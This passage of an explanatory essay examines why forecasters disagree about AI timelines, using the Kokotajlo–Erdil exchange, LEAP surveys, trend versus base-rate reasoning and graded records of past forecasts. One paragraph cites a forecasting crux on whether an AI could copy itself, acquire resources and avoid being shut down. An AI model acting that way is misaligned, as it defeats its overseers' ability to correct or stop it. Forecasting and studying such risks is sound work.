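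Some forecasts also assume a condition that people may leave out when repeating them. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to take over AI research in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and Christiano's one-in-three estimate assumes the current path continues without any slowing down. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance in 2027 if nobody intervenes, and a 30% chance that governments or companies slow development enough to prevent it that year. The overall chance is then 42%. Two forecasters could agree on every technical point and still publish different numbers, because one reports the 60% and the other the 42%. Christiano and the *AI 2027* team are calling for a pause, so they hope the condition will not hold.

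Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain only part of the disagreement. They note that people who have similar training, work in the same organisation and use the same data often reach very different conclusions.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil on an intelligence explosion

Kokotajlo and Erdil both gave a probability for an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo thinks the chance is above 50%, and Erdil puts it at around 20%.

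Erdil says forecasters differ mainly in how strongly they believe in a "software-only singularity", in which the feedback loop continues on a roughly fixed supply of chips and outside data long enough to produce perhaps ten years of progress in six months. He doesn't rule this out, but he thinks the evidence is too weak for high confidence. That is consistent with the wide range of estimates for how much progress extra research effort brings.

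Kokotajlo thinks AI companies are slightly more likely than not to automate all of their research in 2027, though it could take until 2028 or 2029. Progress would then probably accelerate a great deal. As it does, he expects the weaknesses of current models, such as needing far more data than a person needs, to "melt away relatively quickly".

The argument has three steps: automated research by 2028, a large acceleration, and the disappearance of the remaining weaknesses. Modest differences on each step can produce a large difference in the overall probability. If someone gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier steps have happened, the chance of all three is 51%. At 60% each, it is 22%. Neither man gave these figures, but they show how two people could think every step more likely than not and still disagree about as much as Kokotajlo and Erdil do.

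Patel had expected a debate, but they agreed on far more than he thought they would. Both say that a 20% chance is high enough for the world to need a plan. Erdil also expects AI in 2027 to beat any video game on the online store Steam, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. So his median of 2040 for full automation doesn't come from expecting progress to stop soon.

Others find the feedback loop much weaker. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that it would need to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. The economics writer Noah Smith, who published the essay, takes no side on the explosion but thinks AI will look godlike by 2040 with or without one. Forecasters can therefore disagree about whether an explosion will happen before 2029 and still agree about the ten or fifteen years after that.

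### The case for slow adoption

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a new AI method, developing useful products, and getting people to adopt them. Each stage has its own speed, so a breakthrough in methods doesn't make product development or adoption fast. Hospitals, for example, adopt AI slowly for good reason. One company's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, missed two thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it.

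Adoption can also look faster than it is. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Someone who uses a chatbot once a week counts as a user, even if their job stays almost the same.

Forecasters who give early dates reply that AI companies can use their new models before anyone else does, putting them to work on their own research within days, without waiting for a regulator or a hospital board. They add that an agent that uses the same email, files and software as a remote worker may need less reorganisation than electric motors did. If they are right, slow adoption elsewhere would delay AI's economic effects much more than improvements in its abilities.

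The two sides do conflict over AI's abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor think much of the knowledge that people use at work isn't written down, so AI can acquire it only through use in real organisations. Slow adoption would then slow AI's improvement too. This argument is strong for jobs that depend on customers, patients or colleagues. It is weaker for mathematics and programming, where models have improved by practising on problems that a computer can mark, and it offers little reassurance about an AI that attacks computer networks.

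LEAP's experts are spread between these views. FRI asked them to compare AI's impact by 2040 with that of earlier technologies. The experts put a 35% chance on an impact like that of electricity, 24% on one like that of agriculture and 11% on one like that of the rise of humans, which leaves 30% for something smaller.

### Do today's methods lack something essential?

Many researchers think the current approach to AI will never lead to AGI. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of respondents said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Skeptics usually say that current systems lack the ability to keep learning after training, to learn from a few examples or to carry out long plans in unfamiliar situations.

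The survey predates the 2026 results in mathematics and hacking, so some of these researchers may have changed their minds. They may also have interpreted the word "current" differently, for example on whether it includes reinforcement learning with tools.

Erdil used to hold a similar view about long plans. In a discussion with his then colleague Matthew Barnett, he expected AI that drives very fast economic growth to take 30 to 35 years or more, while Barnett expected 10 to 15. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, they disagreed about whether agency, the ability to pursue goals in the world, is a much harder problem than specialised skill. Each new skill brings AI closer to general capability unless agency is much harder, in which case success at mathematics is little evidence of how far AI still has to go.

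Erdil's forecast has since moved only slightly. In April 2025 he and Tamay Besiroglu put AGI in 2045 or later (*AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, 2025). Nineteen months later, after AI had solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics, his median forecast for full automation was 2040.

Kokotajlo accepts that current models have serious weaknesses, but he expects automated researchers to fix them, so he doesn't think these weaknesses have to delay the automation of research. The two sides therefore disagree about whether AI needs human-like learning before it can do research on its own. If it does, automation has to wait for that ability. Otherwise, human-like learning may be one of the first things that automated researchers discover.

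### Why Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind

Patel moved from one side of this argument towards the other within a few months. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. By 13 November he thought AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or possibly a couple of months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and thinks this could happen as early as 2027.

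Patel's main new evidence was AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He thinks AI will make similar progress in AI research, because it resembles the kind of mathematics that AI does best. Progress in both often comes from persistence and from connecting existing ideas from different fields.

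Toby Ord drew a more cautious conclusion from the same results. He sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics, as opposed to proving statements that people have already written down. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and that they matter less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want understanding, and settling conjectures is only a means to it. An AI company mostly wants to know whether a new recipe produces a better model, even if nobody understands why.

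Patel's example is the transformer, which researchers published in 2017. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that people could have invented it two years earlier because its main technique, attention, was already well known. A tireless AI that tried combinations of known ideas might have found it sooner.

The example supports Patel only in part. We can easily see in hindsight which ingredients belonged together, but a search in 2015 would have had to test many other combinations that failed. Each test in AI research uses computing power, one of the bottlenecks that could slow the feedback loop, whereas checking a failed proof in mathematics takes almost no resources. An AI with poor judgement about what to try could use all its available computing power on bad ideas.

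Patel hasn't given up his earlier objections. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he repeats that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. He still thinks it "totally wrong" to look at GPT-6 and conclude that it can automate all office work. But he has changed his mind about whether models need those abilities before they can automate AI research. Kokotajlo disagrees with the researchers who think something essential is missing about the same question.

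Mowshowitz thinks such changes were in the right direction but that many people made them late. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal speed-ups for months before METR confirmed much of Anthropic's account in November. He suggests that people who moved their dates sharply after METR's report were partly making up for not responding earlier. If so, forecasters disagreed earlier in the year partly because they differed in how much they trusted the companies' statements.

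### Different starting points

Forecasters can respond to new evidence in the same way and still disagree because they started with different estimates. Suppose one forecaster gives an intelligence explosion a 50% chance and another gives it 20%, roughly as Kokotajlo and Erdil do. Both then see a result that is twice as likely if an explosion is coming as it would be otherwise. By the rules of probability, the first should move to 67% and the second to 33%, which widens the gap between them from 30 points to 33.

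Strong enough evidence would bring the forecasters' estimates closer together. Two independent results, each four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't, would move them to 94% and 80%. But forecasters also disagree about how strong the evidence is. Anthropic's acceleration is strong evidence for a feedback loop if AI caused most of it. Tadepalli attributes much of it to extra chips, which would make it weaker evidence.

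In LEAP, FRI asked the same people about AI's impact by 2040 in summer 2025 and again nine months later, on a ten-level scale. The average expert's answer rose by 0.2 levels and the average superforecaster's by 0.39. But after the same nine months of news, 15% of participants raised their answer by more than a level, while 11% lowered theirs by more than a level.

### Trends or base rates?

A forecaster's starting point often depends on how much to trust a trend. The alternative is a base rate, which is how often things of a similar kind have happened in the past. LEAP offers a direct comparison, because FRI asked when AI would manage eight-hour software tasks with an 80% success rate on METR's test. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, so the horizon needed 2.4 more doublings. METR's doubling time of 131 days puts the date in March 2027, and the slower long-run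 figure of 196 days puts it in August 2027. (METR calculated both from horizons at 50% success, so the match is rough.)

The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. All three groups knew or could have looked up the trend, and all expected it to slow down. They may have reasoned that most fast trends eventually do.

Nobody can read the right amount of trust off a chart, and a simple calculation shows how much the choice matters. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of a first success from nothing but the number of earlier failures. AI became a research field in 1956, so by 2026 researchers had gone about 70 years without building AGI. After 70 failures, the rule gives

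P(success within *m* years) = *m*/(71 + *m*)

This comes to about 8% by 2032, 15% by 2039 and 50% only in 2097. The rule ignores everything known about AI except that it hasn't reached the goal yet. Now suppose that a forecaster also has a trend model, which gives AGI an 80% chance by 2032 and then rises evenly to 95% in 2050, where it stays. The forecaster's date depends on how much trust each method gets:

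| Trust in the trend | Trust in the base rate | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | Before 2032 |
| 50% | 50% | About 2038 |
| 30% | 70% | About 2057 |

These three forecasters have the same information and the same two models, and they agree about what each model implies, yet their dates cover most of the range in the real debate. The trend model's figures are invented, but any two methods with such different answers would produce a similar spread.

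Both kinds of evidence have weaknesses. A trend can stop when money, chips or suitable training tasks run out. A base rate depends on which past cases the forecaster treats as similar. For most of the seventy years without AGI, researchers had computers millions of times less powerful than today's, so the early failures are weak evidence about the next ten years. A forecaster who counted only the years since ChatGPT would get a far earlier date from the same rule than one who counted all seventy.

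### Who answers, and who pays them?

Survey results also depend on whom the organisers ask. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers in 2023, and 15% replied. According to its *FAQ*, it tried to avoid attracting only people with strong opinions by paying participants and describing the topic in its invitation simply as the future of AI progress. About 10% of those who answered said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so such people can't have dominated the results.

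Some bias remains because researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were only 84% as likely as average to reply, and they expected human-level AI earlier. A representative sample would have given a slightly earlier date. A bigger worry, which Grace and colleagues acknowledge, is that publishing AI research doesn't make someone good at forecasting.

Public debate selects strongly for people who expect AGI soon. Someone who expects it in 2028 has an urgent reason to build a forecasting model and publish updates every few months, while someone who expects it in 2070 has little reason to write about it except to respond to early forecasts. Readers who follow the topic closely will therefore see more early dates than a survey of all AI researchers would produce.

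Money could also bias forecasts. The original LEAP report says leaders of AI companies predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, and FRI's experts expect considerably less progress. Company leaders need investors to pay for data centres, and investors are easier to persuade if a huge reward seems close. But the leaders have also seen models that nobody outside their companies has, so their early dates could come from better information. An outsider can't easily separate the two explanations.

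Commercial interest doesn't explain the whole pattern. Erdil works for Google DeepMind and gives later dates than Kokotajlo, who works for a research group that wants AI development to slow down. *Introducing LEAP* (2025), from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals in the first LEAP surveys. If pay determined people's forecasts, the industry group should have stood out. Sarma and colleagues still recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the companies whose future they predict, and that other researchers test the influential models. FRI also found that panellists with similar forecasts often gave deeply conflicting reasons for them.

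### When sceptics and worried experts talk it through

People might disagree because they haven't heard each other's best arguments. FRI tested this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried group were all experts in relevant fields, and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. Over several weeks they read each other's arguments, discussed them and revised their forecasts.

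They were forecasting the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similar catastrophe by 2100, so the study is only indirectly about timelines. By the end, the worried group's median forecast was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, and neither group had moved much towards the other.

Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important fields by 2100. But they disagreed about what would happen next and how quickly.

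FRI then asked participants to find questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds about the longer-term risk. One of the best was whether an independent testing organisation would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, participants expected the answer to narrow the gap of twenty percentage points by about one point. A sceptic who learned that an AI could do these things might still expect people to contain it, and a worried expert who learned that it couldn't might conclude only that the danger would come after 2030.

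FRI attributes the disagreement to the groups' different expectations about the decades after 2030 and different general views of how the world works. The sceptics tended to assume that change is usually gradual and that dramatic predictions need strong evidence. The worried experts thought that a new kind of intelligence made the past a poor guide. When FRI asked about a wider range of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, the medians were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group.

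## How accurate have forecasts about AI been?

When forecasters can't persuade each other, their earlier forecasts may show which of them to believe. In October 2026, Todd compared past forecasts with what had happened and found that nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public were the furthest off, and AI experts were somewhat closer. The heads of AI companies had mostly expected slightly faster progress than occurred.

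Many of his examples come from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which he joined in August 2025. LiveCodeBench Pro, in the second row, is a set of hard problems from programming contests.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% from Todd, less from most others | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% from Todd, well above the average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
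| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours from most, 6 hours from Todd | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% from most | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion from superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The time-horizon forecast went out of date fastest. In the month the Forecasting Research Institute opened its spring survey, AI reached the level that the panel predicted for the end of the year.

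Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate. Todd and most others correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now. Todd may have been too optimistic about the leading AI companies' revenue, since his median forecast for the end of 2026 was $225 billion.

A different group made much better forecasts of benchmark scores. Around the start of 2025, a project called AI Digest surveyed 421 people recruited mainly through X and its newsletter. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes them as mostly junior AI professionals who worry about catastrophe. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

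| Question for the end of 2025 | Level when the survey began | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2%, or 24% with OpenAI's o3 | 40% | 41% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, or 72% with o3 | 88% | 81% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 25% | 60% | 73% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
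| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

This group's FrontierMath forecast was within one percentage point of the actual score. LEAP forecasters answered the same question months later, and most still expected a score below 32% at the end of 2026. Whether forecasters underestimated AI therefore depends a good deal on which forecasters are considered.

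The AI Digest group made its worst error on revenue. The $4.7 billion starting figure was out of date, and the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But revenue also grew 4.8-fold, while many of the forecasters expected it to double or triple, which would have given at most $19 billion even from the right starting point.

The group also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high in 2025, and OpenAI did. That one outcome doesn't show that 30% was too low, but some of the reasoning behind the forecast was wrong. Forecasters had doubted that a model could give people with only basic training meaningful help in making such weapons, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 met that standard.

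### A surprise in mathematics

The largest error in the record is about when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems. In the December 2024 survey described in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the median forecast was 2054. OpenAI solved one of these problems 21 months after the survey, about 28 years before that date.

The researchers' predicted date had also moved slightly later, away from the right answer, just before AI's progress in mathematics sped up. A year earlier, they had expected such a solution in 27 years, or about 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*.

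People who make forecasts regularly also missed it. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by December 2027. In a mid-2026 copy of Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), the median forecast was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance before 2030. But only 17 people had answered. The question also requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so some of them may have been allowing for slow journals. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who did expect rapid progress. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy".

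### A tournament that closed before ChatGPT

AI began surprising forecasters before 2025. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity and debating them in teams. They last changed their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023).

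Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four AI questions:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (contest mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
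| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. This favours the experts, but it is hard to say how strongly. If the four outcomes were independent, we could multiply the probabilities in each column, and the experts would have given the full set of outcomes about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did. But a general improvement in language models raises scores on all four tests, so the outcomes are not independent. If we count them as a single surprise, the ratio is only between two and four, as it is on each row.

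The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. So they were not simply pessimistic about new technology.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than members of the public. But the typical individual did not beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that these rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly.

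Accuracy on the 38 short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk, so the organisers couldn't use it to judge whose views about the distant future to trust, as they had hoped to. Epoch AI found something similar in the AI Digest survey, where people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

### Forecasts of too much, too soon

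For most of the field's history, the best-known errors were predictions that progress would come sooner than it did. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. He had also co-written the 1958 chess forecast that Huemer cites. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, 29 years after that forecast's deadline.

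Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, said in 2016 that medical schools should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform radiologists within five years. The website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), which grades famous predictions, counts this one as a miss. It cites figures showing that the number of US radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, and that there is still a shortage.

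Hinton made two forecasts, one about how well software would read scans and one about jobs, and these figures test only the second. His advice to stop training radiologists was bad whether or not the first was right. Even if software could find a tumour on a scan as well as a radiologist, hospitals could still need more radiologists, who also choose the right scan, talk to other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

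Driverless cars had a similar history. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla began offering rides to the public only in June 2025, with a small fleet and a safety monitor in each car. Waymo had opened a service in Phoenix in 2020 with no one at the wheel, so the technology worked in one city long before it was common anywhere. Rare, dangerous situations matter much more to a car company than a failed test does to a programmer, who can try again.

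Company leaders have repeatedly predicted what AI would do by a certain date. For 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce. The AI Forecast Ledger marks all three predictions as missed, though its verdict on Altman's is the most debatable. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that Anthropic's coding agent was already earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025, which suggests that many programmers were using it for work.

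Of the five forecasts the Ledger has settled, only Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal by 2025 was correct. The Ledger deliberately picks the loudest predictions, so this isn't a fair sample of what company leaders say. It also uses AI models to check its verdicts. Todd judges company leaders less harshly. He says someone who heard a leader promise a development in six months would have done well to expect it in six to 18 months.

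Enthusiasts outside the companies also overestimated progress in 2025. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes a hope that training models on mathematics and programming would also make them better at messier work, as had happened when developers trained them to follow instructions. Over the year, it became clear that this was not happening to the same extent. Greenblatt had thought models could reach an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, but they didn't reach it until February 2026. In the autumn of 2025, someone reviewing AI forecasts could have concluded that people were expecting too much.

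### How *AI 2027* has done

*AI 2027* contains enough dated predictions for its authors to compare the pace of real events with the pace of the scenario. At 100%, events are keeping up with the scenario, and at 50% they are moving half as fast. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the pace at about 65%. For example, the scenario had the best SWE-bench Verified score rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, slightly exceeded the scenario's figure for the leading company. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

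The authors graded themselves, and the result depends on choices that someone else might have made differently:

- **How to average.** Averaging the 15 predictions in the February review one by one gives 75%. Seven of them concerned computing power, so the authors averaged within each subject first, which gives a lower figure.
- **What to compare with.** Time horizons were growing at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the authors' 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace in the graph that they had published, which contained an error.
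- **Which predictions to include.** The August review left out some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. Part of the rise since February may come from that change.

The authors disclosed all three choices, and the first made their scenario look less accurate. They also list some clearly wrong predictions. They had imagined one company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the leader in early 2026 was at most about two months ahead. China hasn't merged its AI projects, as far as they know, and public concern about AI has grown much less than they predicted.

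Events can lag behind *AI 2027* and still run ahead of what its authors thought likely, because when they published it, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for a superhuman coder were already later than the scenario's date of March 2027. In the August review, AI's contribution to research was one of the areas furthest behind the scenario. The November report on Anthropic changed the comparison again. If METR's estimate is right, the amount by which AI is speeding up AI research is now five months ahead of the scenario, according to Lifland and colleagues.

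Other authors have published scorecards, but they are hard to interpret. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its predictions from 2018 to 2025. That 48% hit rate is hard to judge without a probability for each prediction, because it would be poor for safe predictions but excellent for bold ones. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known 2024 essay series that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the eight major predictions as on track and one, that open models would fade, as clearly wrong. The other four are still open or too early to grade.

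### Why recent errors mostly point the same way

Forecasts since 2022 have mostly been too low on benchmarks and revenue, about right on jobs and output, and too high on public concern. One explanation is that forecasters misunderstand how AI improves. Todd thinks he made two such mistakes in early 2025. He assumed benchmark scores would rise in a straight line. He also wasn't sure the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one.

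The choice of questions probably also contributes to these underestimates. People tend to write questions about benchmarks that models are starting to make progress on, because the others are less interesting to forecast. A record score also can't fall. If the record is 10% and a forecaster predicts 20%, the forecast can be at most ten points too high but up to eighty points too low. Errors measured in points will therefore tend to look like underestimates, even among forecasters with no bias.

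Questions about benchmarks are also answered early. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus, with deadlines between six months and more than six years away. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023. Anyone who grades such a set partway through sees the short-term questions first. For AI, these are mostly about how models perform on tests, while questions about employment, growth and political upheaval come due later. Hinton and the driverless-car companies went wrong on this later kind of question, and the forecasters of 2025 have so far been right to expect little change there.

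Finally, nearly all the recent underestimates come from the same few years and have the same cause, the success of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. A forecaster who did not foresee that one development would have been wrong on a dozen questions.

### Should forecasters now correct for this?

Forecasters should correct somewhat for past misses, but by less than the number of misses suggests. Suppose a forecaster's usual method puts a milestone 12 years away. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the method is biased and the true wait is only six years, so her average expectation is 10.8 years. AI then beats her median forecast on all four questions she is tested on. The chance of this on any one question would be 50% if her method were unbiased and, for this example, 90% if it were biased.

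If the four questions are independent, the chance that her method is biased rises from 20% to 72%, and her average expectation falls to 7.7 years. If the four results have a single cause, they count as one result, so the chance of bias rises only to 31% and her expectation falls to 10.1 years. The same record can justify a correction of about three years or of less than one, depending on how the results are related. AI's recent results are probably between these two cases, since mathematics scores and company revenue are related but don't always change together.

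Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show how a forecaster can overcorrect. In January, Cotra predicted that METR's 50% time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40. In February, after METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, she wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that her forecast already looked much too conservative, and guessed that the year would end with a horizon of over 100 hours. The best models reached about a working week by November, and if their horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will be a little over 50 hours at the end of December. The January forecast would then be too low by a factor of two, and the February one too high by at least as much. This comparison is rough because METR has since changed its tasks.

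Todd says he had fixed both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. If he now moved his dates earlier because of those mistakes, he would be counting the same evidence twice. Tadepalli thinks many people moved their dates too far after METR's November report.

Moving every date by the same amount would also make some forecasts worse. The record gives no reason to expect larger effects on employment or public opinion than forecasters already do. It supports earlier dates mainly for abilities that a computer can test. For those, a forecaster would do better to start from the trend in log-odds than to shift the date by a fixed number of years. Hacking is one of those abilities, and the AI Digest forecasters underestimated progress most on Cybench, a hacking benchmark.

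## How much confidence can a ten-year forecast bear?

Most graded AI forecasts covered one to three years. The claim that AI won't become dangerous within ten years covers a much longer period, over which a small uncertainty about the pace of progress becomes a very large one.

### How a small difference grows

The table starts from the 40-hour time horizon that models had reached by November 2026 and extends it along METR's two trends, the slower one since 2019 and the faster one since 2023. A working year here means 2,000 hours.

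| Time from November 2026 | Doubling every 196.5 days | Doubling every 130.8 days | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 145 hours | 277 hours | 1.9 |
| 2 years | 526 hours | 1,920 hours | 3.6 |
| 5 years | 13 working years | 320 working years | 25 |
| 10 years | 7,900 working years | 5.1 million working years | 650 |

The last row is not a literal forecast, but it shows how little the two trends help in predicting the level AI will reach in 2036. They are much more useful for dating a near milestone. A horizon of one working year is 5.6 doublings away, which would take about 24 months on the faster trend and 36 on the slower. A forecaster who doesn't know which trend to trust can still date that milestone to within about a year.

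The time needed to reach any given level is proportional to the doubling time, so the slower trend always takes 1.5 times as long. When the wait is short, this adds little time. But the faster trend gains almost one extra doubling each year, so after ten years it is more than nine doublings ahead, and its level is more than 500 times higher.

The problem remains even within one trend. METR's interval for the faster trend's doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, and after ten years the two ends give time horizons that differ by a factor of about 2,800. Under the same interval, AI would still reach a one-year horizon between July 2028 and May 2029.

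This uncertainty gives little support to the claim that AI will stay harmless until 2036. Even the slower trend reaches a horizon of 100 working years in mid-2033. A sceptic defending the claim has to argue that the trend will break or that success on METR's tasks is a poor guide to danger.

### Breaks in the trend

Both columns of the table assume that the doubling time stays the same for ten years. METR's interval doesn't allow for a change either. METR calculated the interval by repeatedly redrawing its tasks and test runs at random, so it measures how much the estimate depends on those tasks and runs. It doesn't account for events that could change the doubling time, such as investors no longer paying for data centres in 2031.

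A break in growth could change the forecast more than the choice of trend. If horizons grew at the slower rate for three years and then stopped, they would be just under one working year in 2036, rather than the 7,900 they would reach if that growth continued.

Breaks also become more likely the further ahead a forecaster looks. If a trend has a 10% chance of breaking each year, it has an 81% chance of lasting two years but only a 35% chance of lasting ten. The 10% is an illustration, though the trend in METR's chart seems to have changed speed once already in about seven years. The next change could be a speedup or a slowdown.

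Forecasts can affect the pace of the progress they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the trend of steadily more powerful computer chips. Gordon Moore, who first described it, said it became "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every chip company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the trend. Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon could likewise attract money and staff that speed up its development, or frighten governments into slowing it down.

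### What old forecasts can teach

Checking old forecasts might show how far ahead people can predict. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried this for the funder Open Philanthropy, using forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He concluded that it was hard to learn much from them.

Many past forecasts were too vague to grade. A forecast from 1964 said that by 2000 automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that played excellent chess would count as one. Others were precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two available sources for the actual number disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

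Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities. Few of the studies compared the forecasts with a simple rule, such as extending the existing trend, so a high score might only mean that the questions were easy. Many forecasters had little reason to try hard, because nobody planned to check their answers. Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of old forecasts, but it had some of the same problems.

His review therefore shows that evidence is scarce, not that long-range forecasts have usually failed. A comment on *How feasible is long range forecasting*, a discussion of the review, adds that such forecasting is trivially possible in some cases and trivially impossible in others, so the general question has no single answer. Astronomers can predict eclipses decades ahead, but nobody can name the American president of 2050.

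AI forecasts have the same faults. In a study cited by Sarma and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 predictions of AI's arrival and could not distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had already failed.

The best test of long-range forecasting avoids most of these problems. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997, after the 25-year deadlines had passed. The forecasters had estimated the probability that each of about twenty countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power, and back the claim with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders.

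The score for each forecast is (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The base-rate rule in the table gives every country the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which a change happened. This gives the rule an unfair advantage, because nobody could have known that share in advance.

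| Question | Forecaster | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| New nuclear powers | Non-specialists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| New nuclear powers | Base-rate rule | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Border changes | Specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Border changes | Non-specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Border changes | Base-rate rule | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

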